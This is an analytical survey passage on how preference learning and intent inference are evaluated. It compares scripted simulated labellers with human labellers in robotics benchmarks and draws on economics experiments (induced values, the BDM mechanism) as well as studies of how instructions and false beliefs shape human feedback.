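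The main argument for recovery tests is that they can refute a method. If a program can't find the right ranking from unlimited choices by a simulated customer who satisfies all its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it with a real customer who violates some of them. Before rejecting a method, the researcher has to allow for harmless ambiguity, since a method that returns a shaped or rescaled version of the true reward hasn't failed.

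Recovery tests also find programming errors that real data can hide. Suppose the travel site's programmer gets a sign wrong, so that the program solves for $r$ with the customer's preferences reversed. When tested on the simulated customer, the program returns 0 instead of 2, and the mistake is obvious. With the real customer, the program also gets the discounting wrong, and it returns 1.2. The two errors partly offset each other, and the program correctly ranks the upgrade first. Judged only by the customer's satisfaction, it would seem better than the version with the correct sign.

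Simulations can also show how much data a method needs. If the simulated customer makes 100 choices, the margin of error on $r$ is about 0.44, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,000 choices. A researcher planning a study with real customers could see from this that 50 choices per customer would be too few, even if the human model were perfect.

Lehtinen and Raerinne (2023), in *Simulated Data in Empirical Science*, argue more generally that simulated data can be reliable even if the model that produced them does not imitate the thing under study. By "reliable" they mean that the data give correct information, which is closer to what the previous section called validity. Their example is a study by Plassmann and Tideman of how often voting rules produce perverse results. Because such results are rare and records exist for only a few thousand elections, Plassmann and Tideman generated a million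 artificial ones. They matched these to statistical patterns in the real elections, such as how often there is one clear winner. This was sufficient for their purpose, even though they did not model what voters want or how voters use tactics.

Similarly, in the travel example, a simulated customer with $d = 1$ and $r = 0.8$ is a poor imitation of the real one, who has $d = 0.4$ and $r = 2$, but the two make the same choices whenever the upgrade comes later. A researcher could use the simulated customer to learn how many observations are needed to predict delayed choices accurately, and the answer would also hold for the real customer. The same data would be misleading about what the real customer wants when there is no delay. Lehtinen and Raerinne's argument therefore supports using simulated users for questions about behaviour more readily than for questions about intent.

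They also describe how Santer and colleagues refuted an argument by climate sceptics, who had used a statistical test to claim that satellite temperatures disagreed with climate models. Santer and colleagues applied the test to artificial data that contained no such disagreement, and the test still indicated one. The artificial data had to resemble real temperatures in a few respects, such as how strongly one period's temperature depends on the previous one's, but showing that the test was faulty didn't require simulating the whole climate.

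Showing that a tool works is harder. Lehtinen and Raerinne discuss another case, in which the ecologist Moilanen compared two methods for estimating how animal populations spread and die out. He varied the size of the habitats, the distances between them and the animals' ability to migrate, and his new method did better across the range. They point out that such good performance may be an illusion if the simulated cases leave out relevant features of the real ones.

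For intent inference, that means simulating users whose behavior follows a different model from the one the inference program assumes, as researchers do when they script teachers with built-in errors. If the travel site's programmers had included simulated customers with discount factors from 0.4 to 1, they would have seen the program rank the lounge first for every customer below 0.5. They would still have needed real customers to find out how many people are that impatient.

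## Scripted teachers compared with human labellers

Preference-learning studies usually use scripted teachers, but several research teams have also asked people which clip is better and compared what a simulated robot learned from each set of answers. They mostly used benchmarks, collections of standard tasks whose designers supply a reward function in code.

### How a scripted teacher answers a query

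One much-used benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite, includes a two-legged figure called the walker. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) writes the reward for making it walk as

$$r = \frac{3\cdot\text{standing} + \text{upright}}{4}\cdot\text{move}$$

The "standing" term depends on the torso's height, the "upright" term on its angle, and the "move" term on forward speed. Each ranges from 0 to 1, so the walker's reward is at most 1 at each simulation step.

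To collect a preference, the learning program takes two clips of the walker's recent attempts. The scripted teacher reads off the walker's posture and speed at every step, calculates the reward, and adds up the rewards over each clip. It then reports the clip with the larger total:

$$A \succ B \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t^{A} > \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t^{B}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a clip. The learning program receives the answer but not the totals.

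In an invented example, a scripted teacher compares two 50-step clips of a walker. In clip A, the walker shuffles and earns 0.5 at every step, for a total of 25. In clip B, it strides and earns 1 at each of the first 40 steps, then falls over and earns nothing for the last 10, for a total of 40. The scripted teacher will always prefer B because its total is higher. A person might well choose A because B ends with the walker on the floor.

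Lee and colleagues considered it unrealistic to test methods only with this perfect teacher, so B-Pref adds five imperfect ones. Two of them come from adjusting the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^{A}\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^{A}\right) + \exp\left(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^{B}\right)}$$

The perfect teacher has $\gamma = 1$ and an infinitely large $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the teacher noisy, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes it short-sighted by giving more weight to steps near the end of the clip. The table lists all five teachers, where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two totals. The thresholds of 45 and 20 in the last column are invented.

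| Teacher | Rule | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | $\beta = 1$ | B, except about once in 3 million queries |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | A |
| Mistaken | Reverses the perfect teacher's answer with probability $\epsilon = 0.1$ | B 90% of the time, A 10% |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if $\max(S_A, S_B) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$ | None, if $\delta_{\text{skip}} = 45$ |
| Indifferent | Declares a tie if $\lvert S_A - S_B \rvert < \delta_{\text{equal}}$ | A tie, if $\delta_{\text{equal}} = 20$ |

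The short-sighted teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last 10 steps, so the fall determines its choice. The noisy teacher errs mainly on close calls. If the totals differed by 1 instead of 15, it would pick the worse clip 27% of the time. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time, no matter how obvious the answer is.

Lee and colleagues tested two leading learning methods with each teacher. Both performed well when the teacher skipped queries or declared ties, but often did badly when the noisy or mistaken teacher gave wrong answers. On a task with a four-legged robot, answers from the teachers that skipped queries or declared ties were more useful than perfect answers.

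*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, describes other faults of human labellers, who may tire, get distracted, take minutes to reply, or keep choosing the same option to finish sooner. A programmer could add some of these faults to a scripted teacher, for instance by making it err more often as a session goes on.

Misunderstandings and differences of opinion are harder to add, because all five B-Pref teachers start from the same coded reward. Simulating a labeller who thinks the walker should take small, careful steps would require a different reward, because this person's disagreements with the coded one are not random errors. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which researchers and freelance labellers agreed on only 46% of judgements in a summarising task. The researchers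 agreed with one another on 60% of a small sample, so inattention among the freelancers is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

### Comparisons from 2017 and 2023

In an early comparison from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robotics tasks. For each task, they trained one policy on 700 human answers and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a perfect scripted teacher. Depending on the task, a robot needed one to two times as many human answers as scripted ones to do equally well. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which did significantly better with human answers.

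Some of the variation between tasks may be luck, because Christiano and colleagues ran the human version once per task but averaged five runs for the scripted one. Before the comparison, they also removed the benchmark's penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, because they judged that rewards with such a penalty represented human preferences poorly. A person watching a video can't see torques, so removing the penalty brought the coded reward closer to what people could judge.

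The experiments also covered seven Atari video games, with 5,500 human answers for each. On most games, human answers did about as well as the same number of scripted answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted answers. With human answers, the program never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, a program rarely overtakes a car by chance, so it earns few points to learn from. The labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the program they trained did better than one trained on the game's own score by a standard method.

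Six years later, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, measured how often human and scripted teachers gave different answers. They disagreed often on all the tasks, which involved mazes, moving on legs and handling objects. In one example, where a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze, the human teacher considered the robot's heading but the scripted teacher didn't. The human labellers were the authors, who knew the tasks well, so inexperience can't explain much of the disagreement.

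Two existing methods did worse with human answers than with scripted ones on some easy tasks. Kim and colleagues' method, which drops the assumption that people weigh every moment of a clip equally, did well with both. A researcher who used only a scripted teacher would therefore have underestimated the difference between the methods. Kim and colleagues warned that tests with scripted teachers "can generate misleading information" and called for a new benchmark.

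### Fifty people for every pair of clips

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues made a much larger comparison at Apple in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained the Control Suite's walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained one policy on human answers, one on answers from a perfect scripted teacher, and one directly on the coded reward.

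Training lasted 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of questions between step 10,000 and step 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't tell, and the most common answer became the label. Metcalf and colleagues discarded the pairs that most people couldn't judge, at most 27 in a round, and trained on 100 of the rest, so each policy learned from 1,000 labelled pairs. A total of 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements.

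The scores below are normalised returns. A score of 1 means the policy earned as much of the coded reward as the policy trained directly on that reward.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of questions | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
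| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole of training | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Scripted | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Human labels gave better results than scripted labels after one round. This is the cleanest part of the comparison because every policy starts out the same, so both teachers judged the same clips. From the second round on, each policy produced its own clips, so the teachers judged different ones. The high scores for running probably mean little, because the policy trained on the coded reward would hardly have learned to run that early either.

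Until the last round, the two kinds of label gave nearly equal results on average, but with reported spreads of 0.12 to 0.28, the averages could hide moderate differences. After the last round, the policies' scores differed by more than the spread, which had fallen to between 0.03 and 0.05. The gap was largest for standing, at 0.61 against 0.96.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage of human labels to ties. The first clips showed mostly shapeless movement, and people often had no strong preference between them. The scripted teacher never declared a tie, even when one flailing walker had earned only slightly more reward than the other. This fits B-Pref's result for the four-legged robot, where a teacher that could declare ties was more useful than a perfect one.

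Agreement between the two teachers poorly predicted the difference in score. In the first round, their labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Yet the difference in score was largest for walking and smallest for running.

Agreement among the human labellers was not a much better guide to whether their labels were valid. Metcalf and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just before the human-trained policies fell behind. Training on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, rather than on a random 100, lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.55 for standing and from 0.87 to 0.56 for walking, and made little difference for running. The more reliable labels were therefore no more valid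 by this score, although the score itself is the coded reward.

### Human error or a different standard

The late gap is hard to interpret mainly because of that measure. Metcalf and colleagues score every policy with the coded reward, which also produces the scripted teacher's answers, so a policy trained by that teacher is tested on the same reward it learned from. If the human-trained policy scores lower, people may have judged badly, or they may have judged well by criteria that the coded reward leaves out.

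Suppose people use "walk" to mean a stroll, and the coded reward gives a stroll 0.8 per step because it is a little slow. A policy that strolls exactly as people want would score 0.8, but so would one that moves at full speed and spends a fifth of its time on the floor. The score of 0.80 for human-trained walking is therefore consistent with either policy.

Metcalf and colleagues lean towards human error, suggesting that people are less able than the scripted teacher to guide a policy once the clips closely resemble the target behaviour. The late rounds give this some support, because ties became more common again for walking and running, as one would expect if people could no longer see much difference. But for standing, which has the largest gap, ties continued to fall, people agreed with one another more, and their labels matched the scripted teacher's slightly more often.

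One possible explanation is that the policy exploited errors in the learned reward after labelling stopped. The reward was fixed from step 190,000, and the policy had another 310,000 steps to find behaviour that the reward overrated. Christiano and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they collected all their answers at the start of training. Their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward was frozen at the same point for both of Metcalf and colleagues' policies, though, so this explanation works only if the human labels left more room for such errors. The published scores aren't enough to confirm that.

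The human-trained "walk" is a more direct test of whether people judged clips by the same criterion as the code. Metcalf and colleagues show frames from it and point out that it is actually a run, because both feet are off the ground at once. The labelling instructions could explain this without any human error. Christiano and colleagues told labellers to prefer the clip in which the walker's centre moved to the right or, if the clips were about equal in that respect, the one with the higher centre. Running covers more ground than walking in the same time, so people who followed these instructions would tend to favour it.

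The coded reward wouldn't have corrected them. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) says the walking reward encourages a minimum forward velocity and the running reward a higher one. Neither reward depends on whether a foot stays on the ground. A walker that runs with a high, vertical torso gets the full walking reward, so gait alone can't explain the gap between 0.80 and 0.91. The human-trained policy must have lost reward by moving too slowly at times or by letting its torso dip or tilt.

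So the example fits neither reading well. The coded reward leaves out part of what "walk" means, but the human labels didn't supply it because the instructions left it out too. Metcalf and colleagues printed frames only from policies trained on human labels, so a policy trained by the scripted teacher may also have run instead of walked.

The Ant trained by human labellers, however, earned more of the coded reward than the one trained by the scripted teacher, although the scripted teacher answered according to that reward. Christiano and colleagues had told labellers to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. Staying upright was apparently a good intermediate step towards moving fast. The coded reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

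Labels that depart from the coded reward are therefore not necessarily mistakes, even if one accepts the coded reward as the goal. Biased scoring can't explain the Ant result either, since the scoring favoured the scripted teacher. But the labellers prioritised standing upright because the researchers told them to. In both the Ant and the walker experiments, the researchers set the intent twice, in code and in English, and the labellers worked from the English version.

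In a better test, new judges would watch the finished policies and choose the better walk, without instructions that define walking. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they compared pairs of trained robots in mazes without knowing which method had trained each one. However, the judges were again the authors, and they were comparing learning methods, not human labels with scripted ones.

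### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since made simulated feedback more varied, and some have collected new human labels, but they still usually use the coded reward to define what counts as correct.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulate six kinds of feedback in ten environments:

- ratings from 1 to 10, which depend on how much reward a clip earns;
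- comparisons of two clips;
- demonstrations by an expert program trained on the coded reward;
- corrections, in which the expert redoes a clip and earns more;
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions;
- comparisons of two such groups.

The two kinds based on descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did better for a swimming robot. This ranking shows how much of the coded reward each format can convey, which may differ from how well people can use it. A program can easily average the reward over a group of joint angles and speeds, but a person would struggle to estimate it. Metz and colleagues also leave out comparisons in which the two clips earn similar rewards, where people would probably hesitate most. They add noise in some experiments and recommend human studies to find realistic noise levels.

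*MAVRL* (2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations and signals to stop, all simulated from a known reward. It generates the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which most preference-learning methods also fit, so tests of this kind come close to the inverse crime. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) simulates feedback "as done in prior work" and then varies the simulated person's faults. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users instead of one and adapts B-Pref's five faults to a setting where each user accepts or rejects a single clip. Unlike B-Pref's teachers, these users can have different preferences, but a script still defines them.

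Using a large AI model as the labeller doesn't remove the coded reward either. *PRIMT* (2025) gets its preference labels from such models, then measures the labels' accuracy against ground-truth labels. If a model's label reflected something about a movement that the ground truth leaves out, this measure would count the label as an error.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses a scripted teacher for its main results and adds a small experiment with people. Five volunteers answered 400 queries about a robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's total coded reward above it as a "soft reference", because people don't judge by that total alone. Showing the total gave the volunteers a reason to follow it, so their answers are poor evidence of what they would have preferred without seeing it.

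The same paper tests a scripted teacher that makes mistakes on a button-pressing task. An existing method succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the answers were wrong, and about 2% of the time when 15% were wrong. Metcalf and colleagues' crowd differed from the scripted teacher on 25% to 42% of first-round pairs, yet the crowd's labels produced better policies at that stage. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and methods differ and the crowd's ties count as differences. But they suggest that randomly reversing a scripted teacher's answers doesn't imitate well how people depart from a coded reward.

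Newer human labels more often come from people outside the research team. For *PAWS* (2026), ten non-authors compared clips of a simulated robot arm pressing a button and opening a door, giving 500 answers per task. They had to choose one clip each time and could not call a tie, an option Metcalf and colleagues had found useful.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one method on labels from scripted teachers and on labels from humans. Four people without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm tasks, and the labels for the walking and hopping figures came from Kim and colleagues.

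| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The averages are close, but the results vary by type of task. On the four robot-arm tasks, scores with human and scripted labels differ by less than 2 points, well within the spread between runs. On one walker dataset, scores are 17 points lower with human labels. People and code can hardly disagree about whether a robot has opened a door, but they can disagree about how well a figure walks. Seven datasets are too few to establish this pattern, and human labels did slightly better than scripted ones on the hopping figure.

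Some researchers still treat any departure from the coded reward as an error. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that 60% of the human labels in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted the coded reward for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. They call these percentages "noise ratios" and conclude that the quality of the human labels is the main limit on their method's performance. To support this, they reversed a growing share of labels on a task with a four-legged robot and saw performance drop as the share approached 50%.

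Carelessness doesn't easily explain a figure of 60%. People who answered at random would contradict the coded reward about half the time, and people who paid any attention to the same goal should do so less often. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses human labels for pen tasks from Kim and colleagues' collection, probably the same labels. It describes the labellers as domain experts with specific criteria and says each pen dataset has 100 pairs. With so few pairs, chance alone gives a margin of about 5 percentage points either side of 50%. The 55% could easily be chance, but the 60% is a hint that the experts' criteria and the coded reward conflict.

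Knowing why labellers made their choices would help explain why some contradict a coded reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects such reasons for a simulated off-road vehicle. People watch two drives with the same start and goal, choose one, and mark their reasons, such as a safe distance from obstacles, a shorter path or a smoother ride. If the people who contradicted a coded reward mostly marked "smoothness", and the reward had no term for it, a researcher would have grounds to change the reward before blaming the labellers.

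## Experiments in which people are given a goal to pursue

A researcher can assign participants a goal by teaching it through instructions, displaying it on a screen, or paying people for reaching it. The choices then come from real people, who sometimes slip or misunderstand, but the researcher still has an exact answer to score an inference against. Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game works this way, as do studies in which people role-play customers.

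### Induced values

The fullest theory of this design comes from experimental economics. In 1976 Vernon Smith published a paper on what he called induced value theory. Economists wanted to know whether real trading leads to the prices that theory predicts, but they couldn't observe how much buyers wanted a good. Smith proposed having people trade something worthless in itself and paying them for it according to a schedule the experimenter wrote.

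Suppose the experimenter promises a buyer $V(q)$ for finishing with $q$ tokens, and each token costs $p$. If $U$ is the buyer's utility for money, the buyer's problem is

$$\max_q\; U\big(V(q) - p\,q\big)$$

As long as $U$ rises with money, the best $q$ is the one that makes $V(q) - p\,q$ largest, whatever else is true of $U$. For example, if the experimenter pays $5 for the first token, $3 for the second and $1 for the third, and each token's price is $2, the buyer gains $3 on the first token and $1 on the second but would lose $1 on the third. Buying two is therefore best for rich and poor buyers alike, and the experimenter knows this before anyone trades.

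The theory assumes that people always prefer more money to less when nothing else is at stake. Smith discussed other motives: people may want to avoid the effort of thinking, enjoy a game for its own sake, or care what the other players earn. Experimenters therefore try to make payments large enough to outweigh these motives and often tell people only their own payoffs.

The AI experiments described below use only half of this design. Participants are taught a goal or shown it, but they receive a flat fee or course credit however well they pursue it, so whether they adopt the goal depends on their goodwill.

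### A card worth two dollars

People who want the payment may still misunderstand how to get it. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott tested a standard way of measuring what an item is worth to its owner. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (BDM) proposed the method in 1964. The owner states the lowest price they would accept, and a random draw then sets an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the owner sells for the offered amount, not the stated price. Otherwise the owner keeps the item.

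Under these rules, owners do best by stating what the item is worth to them. Cason and Plott gave people a card that they could exchange for $2 in cash, so the right answer was $2. A person who states $3 keeps the card when offered $2.50 and forgoes 50 cents, while a person who states $1 and is offered $1.50 sells the card for 50 cents less than it is worth.

The method did not return $2, and the values it produced had properties that economists often cite as evidence that preferences depend on framing. Cason and Plott attribute the discrepancy to some participants misunderstanding the rules and behaving as if they would receive their own stated price, as in an ordinary auction.

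A calculation with invented numbers shows how that mistake could look like a preference. Let the offer be equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $4. A seller who expects to receive the stated price $a$ thinks the average payoff is

$$a\cdot\frac{4-a}{4} + 2\cdot\frac{a}{4}$$

which is largest at $a = 3$. If the experimenter raises the highest possible offer to $8, the same seller states $5. The card is worth $2 both times. Under the real rules, stating $3 instead of $2 costs the seller only 12.5 cents on average when offers go up to $4, so experience would correct the mistake slowly. Larger payments might not correct it at all, since a seller who is sure of the wrong rules has no reason to reconsider them.

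If the item had been a coffee mug, nobody could have spotted the error. A researcher who saw owners ask $3 in one session and $5 in another might reasonably conclude that the mug's value to them shifted with the range of offers. Experimenters must already know an item's value to tell a shifting preference from a steady one that people report wrongly. In the version published in 2014, Cason and Plott conclude that researchers shouldn't read choices as revealing preferences without qualification.

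People clearly misreported the value, because it is known to be $2. The explanation is less certain, and *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects* derives two further tests of it, which compare what people do under the BDM rules with what they do in the task they supposedly mistake it for. The experiment shows that a mistake can produce the same data as a framing effect, but not that every framing effect is a mistake.

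### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Preference learning is open to the same trouble, because the program assumes a rule by which people turn wants into answers. Researchers who find that the rule is wrong usually look for a better one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the people's answers instead. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

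The participants learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Each move on an ordinary road loses 1 point, and a coin adds 1. After learning the scoring, participants compared pairs of short routes, mostly three moves long. The learning program received their answers but not the scoring.

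Under the usual preference-learning model, people favour the route with the higher score so far. Another model assumes that people favour the route with less regret, meaning the amount by which the route lowered the best final score still within reach:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the route, $s_0$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are its first and last positions, $r_t$ is the score for each move, and $V^*(s)$ is the most a perfect player could still earn from position $s$.

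In an invented example, a van starts five moves from the destination. The best possible final score is 46, because four moves cost a point each and the fifth earns 50. Route A collects a coin but leaves the van six moves away, with a score of −2 and at most 45 more to earn, so its regret is 3. Route B takes the van three moves straight towards the destination, with a score of −3 and up to 49 more to earn, so its regret is 0. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, a person who chooses by the score so far picks A 73% of the time, and a person who chooses by regret picks B 95% of the time.

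Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. The first displayed each route's score or regret next to it, without telling anyone to use the number. The second taught people to calculate the score or regret, with worked examples and corrected practice. The third only reworded the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The percentages below are the share of choices that matched the rule exactly, and asterisks mark statistically significant increases.

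| What the researchers changed | Target rule | Control group | Influenced group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3%* | Better |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8%* | Better |
| Taught the rule | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5%* | Worse |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4%* | Better |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3%* | Better |
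| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Reworded the question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2%* | Better |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Reworded the question, in a game with chance | Expected final score | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

In the game with chance, the van could enter tunnels that led to random places. A lucky trip improves the expected final score without making the decision to enter any better, so the two rules can give different results.

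In all four experiments without chance, the control groups, which received no steering, followed the regret rule more often than the score-so-far rule. They seem to have cared where a route led, which the usual model ignores. This inference works only because the researchers had taught participants the scoring. If participants had brought their own tastes, a fondness for coins could have explained a choice of Route A.

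Displaying the number had strong effects, but nobody could do it in practice, since calculating the number requires the reward that the program is trying to learn. Teaching participants the rule worked nearly as well within one game. When participants learned a rule in the van game and then judged routes in a new game about a spaceship, only those who had learned the score-so-far rule carried it over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group failed to do so because of fatigue. That group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.2 for the other group. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but it produced a significant shift towards the target rule only when that rule was the score so far.

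The last column needs some caution because the researchers judged better and worse by looking at curves, without a significance test. The curves show how often a program trained on random subsets of the answers found a policy that came close to the best possible score. The groups had only 9 or 10 people each, except in the display experiment, which had about 40 per group. Each person made 50 choices, and the tests of agreement compare individual choices, so a few people could account for more of the differences than the significance levels imply.

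People taught the score-so-far rule followed it much more often, yet the program learned a worse reward from their answers than from the control group's. The paper's conclusion, that all the training improved the learned reward, overlooks this case. The cause is an ambiguity like those in recovery tests. If both routes have three moves, adding a point to every move raises both scores equally and changes no answer. But with enough added points per move, the van would score highest by driving around for ever. Only comparisons in which one route ends early can rule this out, and the set contained too few of the right kind. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which one route reached the destination early, the learned rewards improved. Training people to follow a model more closely can therefore worsen the learned reward, if answers that fit the model carry less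 information about the true one.

#### Better measurement or a better fit

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how people express what they want, not what they want. For this game, the evidence mostly supports that claim, because the learned reward was usually better when judged by the scoring participants had been taught. This is a stricter test than agreement with the rule. In that sense, the training resembles explaining the BDM rules to a confused seller.

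There are reasons to doubt that this carries over to people's own wants. After the teaching, the main test no longer asked about preference. It asked one group "which path has the highest score so far?", which can be answered correctly by arithmetic. Participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for the score so far, so people in the score-so-far group evidently gave some answers that they thought were wrong.

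Suppose a company trained travellers to compare holidays by adding up how pleasant each day was. Their answers would then fit a model that adds up daily rewards better. But a traveller who cares most about how a trip ends would have learned to leave that out, and the company couldn't detect the omission from the improved fit. In the van game, experimenters could detect such an error by checking the result against the scoring they taught. The company has no taught scoring to check against, so it would need other evidence of what travellers want, such as whether they are happy with the holidays it then books.

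The researchers also removed people who scored poorly on a quiz about the game or who preferred a route that ended in hitting a sheep. In the teaching experiment they dropped 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the score-so-far group, and 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the first rewording experiment they dropped 33 of 60. Excluding people who didn't learn the goal makes sense in a study of how people pursue it, but the results then describe people who learned it well. The uneven losses between groups in the teaching experiment also weaken the comparison that random assignment was meant to make fair.

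### Feedback from people who are wrong about the world

A person may know the goal and understand the question but still give misleading feedback because they have a false belief about how the world works. If a traveller avoids a short connection because they wrongly believe the airport is huge, a program using the airport's real size may infer that they enjoy waiting. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested how much such beliefs shape feedback by giving 211 people the same goal but different beliefs.

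The participants, mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University, helped an elf called Elfie plan a walk across a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. The researchers randomly assigned each person to maps that looked grassy or icy, and then to a message saying either that the ground was stable and cliff edges were completely safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants never saw Elfie walk, so nothing that happened in the game could change their minds.

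Everyone then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path along the edge, and gave feedback in three games: choosing between two paths, dragging points on a path to correct it, and placing obstacles to make Elfie replan. Shaheen and colleagues computed the best paths for stable and for slippery ground, then scored the feedback by which set each participant's paths were closer to. The table gives the effects of the danger message compared with the safe one, in standard deviations.

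| | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the rated danger of slipping | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Rise in caution for each unit of rated danger | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Rise in caution that passes through rated danger | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Remaining rise in caution | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Total rise in caution | 1.07 | 0.99 |

The third row is the product of the two rows above it, and the total is the sum of the third and fourth rows. The 95% confidence intervals for the third row are 0.29 to 0.92 on grassy maps and 0.15 to 0.55 on icy ones. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three games, so switching from comparisons to corrections would not remove the problem.

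A total effect of about one standard deviation is large, and random assignment makes it credible. The evidence for dividing it into two routes is weaker, because people's danger ratings were not randomly assigned and a single rating on a five-point scale measures belief only roughly. Some of the remaining effect may come from beliefs that the rating missed, and some may be obedience, since the danger message began with "BE CAREFUL!", although Shaheen and colleagues worded both messages as descriptions of the ground to discourage this. The message could also have changed what people wanted by making them more afraid of falling. The researchers gave everyone the same goal but did not measure how much each person cared about avoiding a hole.

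Shaheen and colleagues collected feedback but did not fit a reward to it, so they can't say how wrong the reward would have been. Skalse and Abate proved that even a small error about how the environment responds can make the inferred reward badly wrong, and the error in this experiment was large. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that their two messages were drastic and that real misconceptions may be subtler.

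#### Beliefs about the learner

People who judge a robot's behaviour may also have false beliefs about the robot. For example, a car might be able to take either a fast road beside a cliff or a slow one inland. Someone who trusts the car might prefer the cliff road, while someone with the same priorities who expects it to swerve would prefer the inland road.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, looked for this effect with videos from a driving simulator. They showed one group a car that drove well, another group a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a third group neither. Everyone then compared the same 15 pairs of clips, all of which showed legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if done badly.

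People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw crashes is the more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video, so the study shows that beliefs can shift labels, but not which way labellers lean without a video.

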